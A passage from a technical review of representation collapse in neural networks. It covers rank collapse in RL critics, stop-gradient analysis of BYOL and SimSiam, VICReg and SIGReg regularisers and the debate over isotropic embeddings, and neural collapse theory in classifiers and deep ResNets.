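On two other tasks, Walker2d and Ant, only some runs exploded. Bu and colleagues tested how well measurements at step 15,000 predicted which runs would explode by step 80,000. In the table, 1 means perfect prediction and 0.5 means no better than chance.

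| Measurement at step 15,000 | Walker2d | Ant |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of value estimates | 0.780 | 0.978 |
| Fall in rank since learning began | 0.792 | 0.935 |
| Share of dormant units | 0.381 | 0.372 |

The fall in rank predicted explosions about as well as the growth of the value estimates did, so prediction can't show which of the two is the cause. Bu and colleagues followed 24 exploding runs more closely and saw a clear change in rank in 14 of them, a median of 500 steps after the value estimates began to change. This timing is only a weak hint that the value estimates are the cause, because the measurements were themselves 500 steps apart.

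They also trained critics with layer normalisation, which rescales the activations of each layer. On Walker2d, none of the 32 runs with normalisation exploded, compared with 17 of 32 without it, and the normalised critics kept a high rank. But in the 15 pairs where neither run exploded, the normalised runs performed worse, with a median score of 84.8 compared with 251.7 without normalisation.

Some collapses seem to be both harmful and permanent. *Force without transmission* (2026) studied networks of depth 12 and 24 whose skip connections had very little weight. The rank of the last block collapsed in eight runs and didn't recover in any of them during 4,000 further steps. Extra loss terms on the representation did not restore the rank in any of the eight runs, even at four times their normal strength.

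## Preventing collapse, and whether all directions should be used equally

If training only minimises the squared distance between two views, every image ends up at the same point, as Hua and colleagues' first experiment showed. BYOL and a simpler method, SimSiam, use roughly that loss and no negative pairs, yet avoid complete collapse. They pass one view's embedding through a small extra network, the predictor, and compare the result with the other view's embedding. A stop-gradient treats that second embedding as a fixed target, so gradient descent adjusts the weights only through the prediction. SimSiam computes the target with the current network, and BYOL with a slowly moving average of its earlier weights. Both methods collapse if either the predictor or the stop-gradient is removed.

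### How stop-gradient acts on each direction

Tian, Chen and Ganguli (2021), in *Understanding Self-Supervised Learning Dynamics without Contrastive Pairs*, worked out the reason for a linear network. Take a single direction in which the images have variance 1 and each view adds independent noise of variance $\sigma^2$. If the encoder multiplies this direction by $w$ and the predictor by $p$, the expected loss is

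$$\tfrac12\,\mathbb E\,(pwx_1-wx_2)^2=\tfrac12 w^2\big[(1-p)^2+\sigma^2(1+p^2)\big].$$

The bracket is never negative, so ordinary gradient descent on $w$ always shrinks it. The only exception is a perfect match, with $p=1$ and no noise. With stop-gradient, $w$ changes only through the prediction $pwx_1$, and the equations become

$$\frac{dw}{dt}=pw\,\big[1-(1+\sigma^2)p\big]-\eta w,\qquad \frac{dp}{dt}=w^2\big[1-(1+\sigma^2)p\big]-\eta p,$$

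where $\eta$ is the strength of weight decay. The bracket is now positive as long as $p$ is below $1/(1+\sigma^2)$. The prediction is then too small for the target, which stays where it is, so gradient descent enlarges both the encoder and the predictor.

Weight decay makes $w^2$ and $p^2$ equal over time, because the difference between them shrinks like $e^{-2\eta t}$. Once they are equal, the predictor follows

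$$\frac{dp}{dt}=p\,\big[p-(1+\sigma^2)p^2-\eta\big].$$

With $\sigma^2=0.25$ and $\eta=0.072$, the bracket is zero at $p=0.08$ and $p=0.72$. A direction that starts above 0.08 converges to 0.72, and one that starts below 0.08 shrinks to zero, so the final spectrum contains only those two values. Stop-gradient can therefore prevent complete collapse while still allowing dimensional collapse.

Treating directions separately requires the predictor's eigenvectors to match the principal components of the embeddings. Tian and colleagues prove that training produces this match under conditions that include equal input variance in every direction and a symmetric predictor matrix. They also observed the match when they trained an 18-layer network with BYOL on STL-10, where some embedding eigenvalues grew and others shrank towards zero.

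When Tian and colleagues repeatedly replaced the predictor with an estimate of the optimal one, accuracy on STL-10 was at most 41%, compared with 74 to 75% when gradient descent trained it. The equations suggest that this happens because the optimal value, $p=1/(1+\sigma^2)$, makes the growth term exactly zero and leaves only weight decay. The team had more success with DirectPred, which sets the predictor's weights from a PCA of its inputs. After 300 epochs on ImageNet, DirectPred reached 72.4% accuracy, compared with 69.9% for a trained linear predictor and 72.5% for the usual nonlinear one.

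The assumption of a symmetric predictor matters in practice. On ImageNet, SimSiam with a symmetric linear predictor did no better than random guessing, while an unconstrained linear predictor reached 68.1% accuracy. Tian and colleagues say that a faster learning rate for the predictor solves this problem.

### Samples that fit no class

In this linear model, mismatches that the network can't remove drive collapse when there is no stop-gradient. *A Minimal Model of Representation Collapse* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) isolates the same cause in an even simpler setting, with no network, where gradient descent moves the embeddings directly. Each class has a movable label embedding $v_i$, and the loss is the squared distance between each sample's embedding and its label's embedding.

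If every sample belongs to one class, the classes don't affect one another. Each settles at a point that depends on where it started, and they stay apart. Now suppose that a fraction $r$ of the samples is tied to all the classes at once, as a stand-in for wrong labels or images that the network can't tell apart. With many samples per class, each label embedding quickly moves to the average of its samples,

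$$v_i=(1-r)\,u_i+r\,s,$$

where $u_i$ is the average of the ordinary samples and $s$ that of the shared ones. The ordinary samples move towards $v_i$ at a rate $\gamma$. Since $v_i$ is slightly closer to the centre than they are, the distance between the classes shrinks at the rate $\gamma r$. With 1% shared samples, the classes merge 100 times more slowly than the samples fit their labels.

Yao and colleagues observed these two stages when they trained small image classifiers with movable label embeddings on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Accuracy on the training images rose quickly and later fell, even though the loss kept decreasing. Accuracy can therefore improve early in training even when collapse has already begun.

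They then added a linear projection, which multiplies a given direction by $w$, and compared the projected samples with the labels and the projected labels with the samples. Let $\delta u$ and $\delta v$ be the deviations of a class's samples and label from the overall mean. With stop-gradient, training comes to rest when

$$w\,\delta u=\delta v,\qquad w\,\delta v=(1-r)\,\delta u .$$

Both equations hold for nonzero deviations if $w^2=1-r$. The projection then shrinks this direction by just enough to compensate for the pull of the shared samples. Without stop-gradient, the corresponding equations give

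$$\delta v=(1-r)\Big(\frac{2w}{1+w^2}\Big)^2\delta v .$$

The fraction in brackets is never larger than 1, so for any $r>0$ the only solution is $\delta v=0$, which means all the classes coincide.

With several dimensions, stop-gradient allows two kinds of direction. The classes merge along directions where the squared projection matrix has eigenvalue 1, but can stay apart along those where it has eigenvalue $1-r$. In simulations, the eigenvalues clustered near these two values, with some near zero. The theory shows that uncollapsed resting points exist, but not that every run reaches one. Yao and colleagues warn that rare collapses may still occur in long runs.

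### Putting the spectrum in the loss

Stop-gradient influences the spectrum only indirectly. Bardes, Ponce and LeCun (2021), in *VICReg*, instead add two penalties to the squared distance between views. For a batch of embeddings with $d$ coordinates and covariance matrix $C$, the penalties are

$$v=\frac1d\sum_j\max\big(0,\;1-\sqrt{C_{jj}+\epsilon}\,\big),\qquad c=\frac1d\sum_{i\neq j}C_{ij}^2 ,$$

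where $\epsilon$ is a small constant. The variance penalty $v$ is positive whenever a coordinate's standard deviation is below one. It uses the standard deviation because a penalty on the variance itself would push more and more weakly as the embeddings came together, and they could still collapse.

The covariance penalty $c$ has a simple relation to the spectrum. If every coordinate has variance one, the eigenvalues sum to $d$ and their squares sum to $d+dc$, so

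$$c=\frac{d}{\text{participation ratio}}-1 .$$

Lowering the covariance penalty is then the same as raising the participation ratio. For two coordinates with a correlation of 0.8, the eigenvalues are 1.8 and 0.2, the participation ratio is 1.22 and $c$ is 0.64. At zero correlation, both eigenvalues are 1, the participation ratio is 2 and $c$ is zero. Both penalties are necessary because the variance penalty alone allows all coordinates to be copies of one another, and the covariance penalty alone is zero when every image has the same embedding.

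Bardes and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet with 8,192-dimensional embeddings. Linear probes on its representation reached 73.2% accuracy, the same as for Barlow Twins. They list 69.3% for SimCLR, 74.3% for BYOL and 76.5% for training with labels. Controlling the spectrum directly therefore works about as well as stop-gradient, and the reason it prevents collapse is much easier to see.

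However, the penalties depend on estimates from one batch. A batch of 2,048 centred embeddings has at most 2,047 nonzero eigenvalues, so if each of the 8,192 coordinates has variance one, $c$ cannot fall below about 3. Much smaller batches make the estimates unreliable, which is a problem for three-dimensional medical scans because they can be so large that only one or two fit in memory. In *IConE*, Almpanakis and Kreshuk (2026) address this by storing a trainable vector for every image in the dataset. Their loss spreads these vectors apart and pulls each image's embedding towards its own vector, so the spreading covers the whole dataset even when a batch contains one image. On biomedical images, they report better results than existing methods for batches of 1 to 64.

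Another weakness is that the penalties act on the projector's output, while later tasks use the encoder's. In *SADL*, Sun, Feng and colleagues (2026) studied two models that learn to predict what happens in simulated control tasks. At the start of training, the encoder gave all inputs almost the same vector. Differences between inputs made up only 0.01% of the total squared length, and only 3 to 5% after one epoch. The projector's batch normalisation subtracts the batch mean, so adding the same vector to every representation doesn't change the projector's output, and no penalty computed from that output can remove a shared vector.

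The effective rank in these models was about 15 for the representation and 20 for the embedding. When Sun and colleagues added a penalty on the encoder itself, both ranks rose to about 53, and the share of collapsed runs fell from 50% to zero.

### Does higher rank mean a better representation?

If collapse removes useful information, the number of dimensions in use might indicate how good a network is. Garrido and colleagues found that RankMe, the effective rank of the embeddings, predicts how well linear probes on the representation perform, including on datasets not used for training. RankMe can be computed without labels or training a probe, so it is useful for choosing training settings, which researchers usually tune with ImageNet's labelled validation images.

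A high effective rank doesn't guarantee good embeddings, though. Saunshi and colleagues' shuffled embeddings have the same covariance matrix, and so the same effective rank, as the good embeddings they were made from. RankMe can therefore only work for comparing networks whose training already tends to place similar images together.

Deliberately raising the rank greatly improved Hua and colleagues' network but barely helped Manna and colleagues' network. In Gulcehre and colleagues' experiments, rank correlated with performance only among similar agents. The evidence supports using rank to compare closely related training runs and to detect severe collapse, but it doesn't show that raising the rank of a working network will improve it.

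### The case for an isotropic Gaussian

Rank is highest when every direction has the same variance. Balestriero and LeCun (2025) argue in *LeJEPA* that embeddings should also follow an isotropic Gaussian, a normal distribution with equal variance in every direction. Their method is a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which trains a network to predict one view's embedding from another's.

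A linear probe with a penalty on large coefficients multiplies the coefficient for a direction with variance $\lambda$ by $\lambda/(\lambda+\alpha)$, where $\alpha$ is the penalty strength. If $\alpha$ is 0.5 and the embedding has variances of 4 and 1, the probe underestimates the first coefficient by 11% and the second by 33%. If the same total variance is split equally, with 2.5 in each direction, it underestimates both by 17%. Unequal variances therefore help a task that depends on the first direction and hurt one that depends on the second. Equal variances give the smallest worst-case error, so they are the safest choice when the later task is unknown.

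Without the penalty, the estimated coefficients are unbiased, but their total variance is proportional to the sum of $1/\lambda$. This sum is 1.25 when the variances $\lambda$ are 4 and 1, and 0.8 when both are 2.5. Averaged over the data, however, the predictions are equally uncertain in both cases. A direction with less variance has a more uncertain coefficient but contributes less to the prediction, and these two effects cancel exactly.

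These results concern only the covariance. Balestriero and LeCun single out the Gaussian by analysing two probes that predict from nearby examples, one nearest-neighbour and one kernel-based. For small neighbourhoods, the error from averaging over neighbours grows with the Fisher information, which measures how steeply the density of embeddings changes. The isotropic Gaussian has the lowest Fisher information of any distribution with the same total variance. For the kernel method, they prove that the isotropic Gaussian minimises an upper bound on the error.

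### How SIGReg compares a batch with a Gaussian

Testing directly whether a batch follows a high-dimensional Gaussian is expensive. Balestriero and LeCun use a theorem that two distributions are identical if their projections onto every line are identical. Their regulariser, SIGReg, checks a random selection of lines:

1. At each training step, draw new random unit vectors $a$. They recommend 1,024 of them.
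2. Project the embeddings $z_1,\dots,z_n$ of the batch onto each vector, which gives $n$ numbers $a^\top z_j$.
3. Compute the average $\hat\varphi(t)=\frac1n\sum_j e^{it\,a^\top z_j}$ at 17 values of $t$ between −5 and 5. This is the empirical characteristic function, which encodes the distribution of the numbers.
4. Compare it with $e^{-t^2/2}$, the characteristic function of a standard normal distribution, by computing

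$$T(a)=n\int w(t)\,\big|\hat\varphi(t)-e^{-t^2/2}\big|^2dt,$$

where $w(t)$ gives less weight to large $t$.

5. Average $T(a)$ over all the vectors.

The full loss is $(1-\lambda)$ times the squared distance between views plus $\lambda$ times SIGReg, with a recommended $\lambda$ of 0.05.

SIGReg can detect structure that VICReg's penalties miss. Suppose the first coordinate is standard normal and the second equals the first or its negative with equal probability, so the points form an X. Both coordinates have variance one and their correlation is zero, so both of VICReg's penalties are zero. But if we project the points onto one arm of the X, all points on the other arm project to a single value, and the projection's characteristic function clearly differs from that of a normal distribution.

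With SIGReg, LeJEPA needs neither a predictor nor stop-gradient. Balestriero and LeCun report a linear-probe accuracy of 79% on ImageNet for a large vision transformer. The training loss had a rank correlation of about 0.85 with accuracy, and nearly 0.99 after adjusting for $\lambda$, so the loss, like RankMe, could be used to choose settings without labels.

The experiments don't directly test the argument for isotropy, because SIGReg acts on the projector's output and the probe uses the encoder's. In one comparison, giving SIGReg more dimensions to use equally didn't help. Probe accuracy was 75.3% with a 64-dimensional projector output and 73.7% with a 1,024-dimensional one.

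### Collapsed batches that pass the test

Das and Chaudhari (2026), in *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be*, dispute both SIGReg and its target, an isotropic Gaussian distribution. They confined batches of 256 embeddings to random subspaces of a 64-dimensional space and used gradient descent to minimise SIGReg. At the 5% level, SIGReg's own statistical test accepted all batches of rank 48 and 90% of those of rank 32 as isotropic Gaussian.

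The reason is that a random line combines many directions. If 48 of 64 dimensions share the total variance equally, the variance along a random line is still 1 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.10 from line to line. With 256 samples of a true isotropic Gaussian, the measured variance has a standard deviation of 0.09 from chance alone, so the two cases look almost the same, and checking more lines doesn't help. A batch of 1,024 reduces the chance variation to 0.04, and SIGReg then rejects the batches of rank 48.

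Das and Chaudhari's formula also connects SIGReg to VICReg. For Gaussian embeddings with variance one in each coordinate, the amount by which SIGReg exceeds its usual value for an isotropic batch is, on average, roughly proportional to

$$\frac{n-2}{d+2}\;c ,$$

where $c$ is VICReg's covariance penalty. SIGReg thus does push towards equal variances, but the push gets weaker as the dimension increases.

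Das and Chaudhari constructed the low-rank batches to pass the test, so the batches show that SIGReg permits low-rank embeddings but not that training produces them. Their measurements of trained networks are more relevant. On a dataset of small images with 200 classes, the participation ratio of LeJEPA's 64-dimensional embeddings was 22.6 after 40 epochs and about 40 after 200. The variance was becoming more evenly spread across directions, but the embeddings were still far from isotropic.

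### Should the length of an embedding depend on its direction?

The second objection is that the isotropic Gaussian conflicts with the other half of LeJEPA's loss, the squared distance between views. In an isotropic Gaussian, an embedding's length is independent of its direction. The squared distance is proportional to $\rho^2D$, where $\rho$ is the length of the embeddings and $D$ measures how much the views disagree in direction. Suppose two images have disagreements of 0.1 and 0.4, and one must have an embedding of length 2 and the other of length 1. The total is $4\times0.1+1\times0.4=0.8$ if the image with less disagreement gets the longer embedding, and 1.7 if the other image does. Training therefore favours short embeddings for ambiguous images. These embeddings tend to lie in particular directions, between the centres of classes, so training favours making length depend on direction.

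To test whether this dependence is useful, Das and Chaudhari replaced SIGReg with separate penalties. One makes the embeddings' lengths follow the distribution they would have in an isotropic Gaussian. Another does the same for the angles between embeddings, which makes their directions uniform. An optional third makes length and direction independent. They trained a vision transformer on a 100-class subset of ImageNet three times with each version.

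| Regulariser | Linear-probe accuracy | Measured dependence of length on direction |
|---|---|---|
| SIGReg | 78.92% | 86.8 |
| Length and angle penalties, with independence | 79.98% | 18.7 |
| Length and angle penalties, without independence | 81.00% | 114.7 |

The last two rows are the fairest test of the independence requirement, and dropping that requirement gained about one point. The gain over SIGReg in the second row suggests that enforcing the Gaussian target more accurately also helps.

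The angle penalty is more sensitive than SIGReg because it uses every pair of embeddings. In an isotropic batch of 256 embeddings with 64 dimensions, the average squared cosine between two embeddings is about 0.0156, with a standard deviation of about 0.0001. If the batch has rank 48, the average is at least 0.0170 however the embeddings are arranged, which is 11 standard deviations above the isotropic average.

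A refined version, PolarReg, reached 82.42% in the same setting. On the full ImageNet dataset, a vision transformer trained for 100 epochs scored 75.5% with PolarReg and 72.1% with LeJEPA. Das and Chaudhari measured all of these results themselves, including the LeJEPA baselines. They also found that LeJEPA's accuracy on the 100-class subset varied by up to 7.7 points depending on $\lambda$, whereas Balestriero and LeCun describe its performance as stable. In Das and Chaudhari's comparison, PolarReg was less accurate than iBOT, an older method in which a student network learns from a teacher network. A model of the same size trained for 400 epochs reached 76.7% with PolarReg and 79.8% with iBOT.

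The paper's title suggests a stronger conclusion than its experiments support. Das and Chaudhari prove that if their length and angle targets are met exactly, every eigenvalue of the embeddings' second-moment matrix (the covariance matrix without subtracting the mean) lies within $2/\sqrt d$ of 1, or between 0.875 and 1.125 when $d = 256$. On the small-image dataset, the version without the independence penalty also had a higher participation ratio than SIGReg, at 49 to 53 out of 64. So their results are evidence against making length independent of direction, but not for unequal variances.

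Das and Chaudhari also argue for unequal variances because LeJEPA's guarantee covers the worst possible task, whereas natural tasks have structure and can benefit from embeddings that reflect it. The earlier probe example is consistent with this, since a task that depends on the first direction has a smaller error with variances of 4 and 1 than with equal variances. The PolarReg experiments don't test whether natural tasks depend mostly on the high-variance directions of trained embeddings.

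## Neural collapse in classifiers

LeJEPA is designed for equal variance in every direction because the later task is unknown. By contrast, a classifier's labels define its task from the start, and ordinary training spreads the variance of its last layer equally over just enough directions to separate the classes. This is neural collapse, which Papyan and colleagues described as four properties that emerge together late in training.

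Let $h$ be the last-layer features of an image, $\mu_c$ the mean features of class $c$, and $\mu_G$ the mean over all classes. The final step of the network gives class $c$ the score $w_c^\top h+b_c$ and predicts the class with the highest score. The four properties are:

1. Variability collapse: the within-class covariance $\Sigma_W$ goes to zero.
2. Simplex structure: the centred class means $\mu_c-\mu_G$ become equally long, and the cosine between any two approaches $-1/(C-1)$.
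3. Self-duality: the classifier's weights become proportional to the centred class means. If $W$ has the rows $w_c$ and $M$ has the columns $\mu_c-\mu_G$, then $W^\top/\|W\|-M/\|M\|\to 0$.
4. Nearest-centre classification: the predicted class becomes the one with the nearest mean,
$$\arg\max_c\,(w_c^\top h+b_c)\;\to\;\arg\min_c\|h-\mu_c\| .$$

Papyan and colleagues trained 480 VGG, ResNet and DenseNet networks on seven image datasets with classes of equal size. They tried 10 learning rates for each architecture on ImageNet and 25 on each of the other datasets, then measured the network with the lowest test error for each of the 21 combinations of architecture and dataset. They trained for 300 or 350 epochs, well past the point where training accuracy reached 99.9%, or 99.6% on ImageNet. The deviations from all four properties kept shrinking after that point.

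### Three classes and ten classes

The lowest cosine that all pairs of $C$ vectors can share is $-1/(C-1)$. If the vectors have length one, the squared length of their sum is $C$ plus $C(C-1)$ times their average pairwise cosine. Since this can't be negative, the average cosine is at least $-1/(C-1)$, and vectors that sum to zero reach that limit. For three classes the cosine is $-1/2$, so the class means are 120 degrees apart and their endpoints form an equilateral triangle. For ten classes the cosine is $-1/9$, and the means are about 96 degrees apart.

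Suppose the three class means are $(1,0)$, $(-\tfrac12,\tfrac{\sqrt3}2)$ and $(-\tfrac12,-\tfrac{\sqrt3}2)$. Both coordinates have variance $\tfrac12$ and their covariance is zero, so the variance is $\tfrac12$ along every line in the plane, and any two perpendicular axes are equally valid principal components. With ten classes and means of length one, the variance is $\tfrac19$ in every direction of a nine-dimensional subspace. PCA on the features of such a network reliably finds this subspace but does not single out any direction within it. If a real network's nine eigenvalues differ slightly, the individual components reflect small departures from collapse.

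Self-duality and nearest-centre classification are not independent discoveries. Papyan and colleagues prove that if the features have exactly the first two properties, the best least-squares classifier on those features has the other two. They prove the same for the classifier with the widest margin, which gradient descent approaches when it minimises cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, on fixed features. The nearest-centre rule follows from

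$$\|h-\mu_c\|^2=\|h\|^2-2\mu_c^\top h+\|\mu_c\|^2 .$$

If the class means sum to zero and have equal lengths, the squared distances from $h$ to the means differ only in their inner-product terms, so the nearest mean is the one with the largest inner product with $h$. Self-duality makes that inner product proportional to the class score. The collapse of the features to their class means and the even spread of those means still need explaining.

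### The unconstrained features model

Mixon, Parshall and Pi (2020), in *Neural collapse with unconstrained features*, proposed a model that ignores how a network computes its features. Each training example simply gets its own feature vector, which gradient descent can move freely along with the classifier. Later versions usually add weight decay, which makes the result easy to derive. With squared error, the loss is

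$$L=\tfrac12\sum_{c,i}\|Wh_{i,c}+b-y_c\|^2+\tfrac{\gamma}{2}\Big(\|W\|^2+\sum_{c,i}\|h_{i,c}\|^2\Big),$$

where $h_{i,c}$ is the feature vector of example $i$ in class $c$, and the target $y_c$ has a one in position $c$ and zeros elsewhere.

For a fixed classifier, each example contributes $\tfrac12\|Wh+b-y_c\|^2+\tfrac\gamma2\|h\|^2$ to the loss. This term is minimized by a single feature vector $h$, which is the same for all examples in class $c$. At the optimum, all examples in a class therefore have identical features, a property called variability collapse.

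It is then enough to keep one feature vector per class, because more copies only change the effective strength of the penalty. The best bias $b$ absorbs the average target, and $WM$ has to match what remains, $I-\tfrac1C\mathbf 1\mathbf 1^\top$. This matrix has $C-1$ singular values equal to 1 and one equal to 0. Along a direction with singular value $s$, let $w$ be the strength of the classifier and $m$ that of the features. The direction adds

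$$\tfrac12(s-wm)^2+\tfrac\gamma2(w^2+m^2)$$

to the loss. For a given product $z=wm$, the penalty is smallest when $w=m$, and the loss becomes $\tfrac12(s-z)^2+\gamma z$. It has its minimum at

$$z=s-\gamma\quad\text{if }s>\gamma,\qquad z=0\quad\text{otherwise.}$$

A standard matrix inequality shows that mixing directions cannot lower the loss further. Since $s=1$ for all $C-1$ directions, they all end with the same strength, $1-\gamma$. Because $w=m$ in each direction, $W=M^\top$, which is self-duality, and

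$$M^\top M=(1-\gamma)\Big(I-\frac1C\mathbf 1\mathbf 1^\top\Big).$$

With three classes and $\gamma=0.1$, the diagonal entries are 0.6 and the off-diagonal entries are $-0.3$. Each mean therefore has squared length 0.6, and the cosine between two means is $-0.3/0.6=-\tfrac12$. After adding the bias of $\tfrac13$, the network gives the correct class a score of 0.933 and each of the other two a score of 0.033.

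*Neural Collapse versus Low-rank Bias* (Súkeník, Lampert and Mondelli, 2024) lists proofs of the same result for cross-entropy, and proofs that the model, like linear autoencoders, has no false minima.

Mixon and colleagues' original model has no weight decay, and its loss is zero for many arrangements that are not collapsed. For example, any component that the classifier ignores can be added to the features at no cost. Small starting weights exclude these solutions. In a special subspace of starting points, each eigenvalue $\lambda$ of $WW^\top$ follows

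$$\frac{d\lambda}{dt}=2\lambda(\sqrt n-\lambda)$$

for $n$ examples per class. This is the equation that Saxe and colleagues found for deep linear networks, with $\sqrt n$ as the singular value. All $C-1$ directions have the same singular value, so the labels give no reason to learn one before another. For other small starting weights, Mixon and colleagues have an approximate analysis of early training and a simulation with three classes.

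The model doesn't include the inputs, so exchanging the labels of any two images only swaps their feature vectors at the optimum. This helps explain why so many datasets lead to the same geometry, but the model can't predict a new image's feature vector or which visual features the network uses. It also penalises features directly, whereas real weight decay penalises the weights that compute them, and the size of those weights depends on the images.

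### Unequal classes and continuous targets

The equal eigenvalues come from the balanced labels. Suppose class $c$ has $n_c$ examples and, for simplicity, there is no bias. The target matrix then has singular values $\sqrt{n_c}$, and the score of the correct class is $1-\gamma/\sqrt{n_c}$, or zero if $\gamma$ exceeds $\sqrt{n_c}$. With $\gamma=1$, a class of 100 examples has a score of 0.9 and a class of 4 has a score of 0.5. The larger class also contributes nine times as much to the features' total squared length, so the features again have leading directions. With $\gamma=2$, the features of every class with four or fewer examples are all zero, so the network can't distinguish these classes from each other.

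Papyan and colleagues avoided this problem by using classes of equal size. Fang, He and colleagues (2021) studied classes of unequal size in *Exploring Deep Neural Networks via Layer-Peeled Model*, whose subtitle refers to "minority collapse".

The derivation also works for regression, where the targets are continuous numbers. If the loss and the feature penalty are averages over the examples, each $s$ is the standard deviation of the targets along one of their principal components. If these standard deviations are 4 and 1 and the penalty is $\gamma=0.5$, the feature variances are 3.5 and 0.5. The principal components of the features are therefore those of the targets, in the same order.

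In *Deep Neural Regression Collapse*, Rangamani and Unal (2026) looked for this structure in trained networks, including in layers before the last. Their tasks included imitating a controller for simulated robots, predicting speed and steering angle from driving images, and estimating age from face photographs. They counted a layer as collapsed if nearly all the variance of its features lay in as many principal directions as there were targets. In collapsed layers, the features also matched the targets up to scale and rotation, the weights acted on the same directions, and a linear map predicted the targets about as well as the whole network did. Several layers near the output met all these conditions.

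Features can collapse to fewer dimensions than there are targets. They collapsed to one dimension on a dataset whose four targets were highly correlated timings of the same computation, and to two dimensions when ten synthetic targets were generated from two underlying dimensions.

Weight decay was necessary for full collapse in these experiments. On the driving images, networks trained with a weight decay of 0.005 collapsed. Those trained with 0.0005 or less did not, but their training and test losses were also low, so accurate prediction doesn't require collapse. Too much weight decay produced collapsed layers with higher losses, which is consistent with the threshold $s>\gamma$.

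### Why several layers favour lower rank

Researchers have also found neural collapse in earlier layers of classifiers, where they call it deep neural collapse. To study it, Súkeník and colleagues added more layers to the unconstrained features model. In their model, the free features pass through $L$ weight matrices with ReLUs between them, and weight decay applies to the features and every matrix.

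The extra layers change the penalty for using a direction. Ignoring the ReLUs, suppose a direction needs a total strength $z$ and passes through $p$ factors, counting the features as one. The penalty, which is the sum of squared weights, is smallest when each factor has strength $z^{1/p}$, and it then equals $p\,z^{2/p}$. With two factors, the penalty is 8 for either four directions of strength 1 or a single direction of strength 4. With eight factors, it is 32 for the four directions and 11.3 for the single one. As the number of factors grows, the penalty depends less on how strong the directions are and more on how many there are.

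A classifier with ten classes needs nine directions at its output, but it can use fewer in the middle layers and let the last ReLU restore the rest. Súkeník and colleagues constructed such a solution by assigning each class one of the ten pairs that can be formed from five objects. In the middle layers, the class with the pair $\{1,2\}$ has the features $(1,1,0,0,0)$, so the ten classes need only five dimensions. The cosine between the features of two classes is $\tfrac12$ if their pairs overlap and 0 otherwise.

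The last hidden layer has ten units, also one per pair. Each unit gives the two objects in its own pair a weight of $-1$ and the other three a weight of $+1$. The unit's input is $-2$ for its own class, 0 for a class whose pair overlaps with its own, and 2 for a class whose pair doesn't, so only classes with non-overlapping pairs activate it after the ReLU. The ten class vectors span five dimensions before the ReLU and ten after it, so a final linear layer can give each class its own score.

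Súkeník and colleagues prove that this kind of solution has a lower loss than deep neural collapse when there are at least three matrices and ten classes, or at least four matrices and six classes. The even spacing of the classes is then no longer optimal, but variability collapse in the last layer still is, because identical features within a class are compatible with low rank.

In their experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10, gradient descent found solutions of very low rank. Strong weight decay, high learning rates and narrow layers made this more likely. With weak weight decay, low learning rates or wide layers, training often ended in deep neural collapse even though a better solution existed. In *The Persistence of Neural Collapse Despite Low-Rank Bias*, Garrod and Keating (2024) extended the result to cross-entropy and argued that deep neural collapse is common in practice because it takes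 up more of the loss landscape than the alternatives. Beaglehole, Súkeník and colleagues instead explain the collapse by how strongly a network's output responds to changes in its input.

### Why residual connections change the result

A year later, the same team showed in *Neural Collapse is Globally Optimal in Deep Regularized ResNets and Transformers* (Súkeník, Lampert and Mondelli, 2025) that every global optimum of these networks is approximately collapsed, and that the approximation improves as the network gets deeper. This result is consistent with their earlier theorem, despite seeming to be its opposite, because the two are about different networks.

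| | Plain layers (2024) | ResNets and transformers (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Free features, no data | Real inputs with consistent labels |
| Residual connections | No | Yes |
| Cost of passing features on unchanged | Grows with the number of directions | Zero |
| Length of the final features | Penalised | Fixed by layer normalisation |
| Number of layers | Any fixed number above a small minimum | Approaches infinity |
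| Loss | Squared error | Squared error or cross-entropy |

Residual connections let a network pass on directions without adding to the weight penalty. A plain layer needs nonzero weights for every direction it passes on, so each direction adds to the penalty in every layer. A residual block adds its input to its output, so it passes on every direction even when all its weights are zero.

Residual blocks can also transform features with only a small penalty on their weights. Suppose a network has to multiply a number by $e\approx2.72$ and each of its $L$ blocks multiplies it by $1+x$. Setting $x=1/L$ is close enough when $L$ is large, and the squared weights then sum to $L\times(1/L)^2=1/L$, which is 0.1 for ten blocks and 0.01 for a hundred. Súkeník and colleagues use this idea to move each training example along its own path to any position they choose, with a total penalty that approaches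 zero as depth increases. This leaves a penalty on the last weight matrix and a set of features that can lie anywhere on a sphere, which is a single-layer unconstrained features model, for which collapse is optimal.

This argument requires blocks with one weight matrix in the part that processes each position separately, but standard transformers have two. With two, a block multiplies the number by $1+x^2$, so $x$ has to be about $1/\sqrt L$, and the sum of squared weights stays constant as $L$ grows. For such networks, the theorem holds only if weight decay in all but the last layer becomes weaker with depth. With constant weight decay, the optimum doesn't approach collapse for some datasets, and its structure in general is an open question.

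The theorem also doesn't show that gradient descent finds the optimum. Súkeník and colleagues trained ResNets and transformers with between 2 and 34 blocks on two image datasets and a set of film reviews. The final features were closer to collapse in deeper networks, which supports the theory. For the reviews, however, the team reported only the runs that converged. They don't expect ordinary collapse in language model pretraining, where the same context can have several correct continuations.

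### Depth without weight decay

Strong weight decay is only one reason that depth favours low rank. In their May 2026 preprint *The Implicit Bias of Depth*, Garrod, Keating and Thrampoulidis removed weight decay from the deep model and trained it with cross-entropy. They also removed the ReLUs, so the free features pass through a deep linear network.

Cross-entropy never reaches zero, so without weight decay the weights keep growing. Training then tends toward weights with a large margin relative to their overall size, where the margin is the correct class's score minus the highest other score. Suppose the feature matrix and each of the $L$ weight matrices have squared entries that sum to one. If each has $r$ equal nonzero singular values, these are $1/\sqrt r$, and the norm of the product is $r^{-L/2}$. With fewer directions (smaller $r$), each singular value is larger and the product shrinks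 less from layer to layer.

Low rank has a disadvantage too, because classes crowd together in fewer dimensions. For ten classes, one can compare the nine-dimensional simplex with a decagon, which places the classes at equal intervals around a circle. With one example per class, the margins are:

| Weight matrices after the features | Simplex, rank 9 | Decagon, rank 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.111 | 0.019 |
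| 2 | 0.037 | 0.014 |
| 3 | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| 4 | 0.004 | 0.007 |

The simplex has a larger margin than the decagon with up to three matrices, and the decagon has the larger margin from four. Garrod and colleagues prove that some other arrangement beats the simplex with fewer matrices, from two matrices and six classes or three matrices and four classes. As depth approaches infinity, the regular polygon becomes the best of the arrangements in which features are identical within each class, all features have the same length, and the matrix of scores is symmetric with no negative eigenvalues. Such arrangements are known as softmax codes. Researchers first found them in networks whose last layer was too narrow for a simplex, so depth can have a similar effect to a narrow layer.

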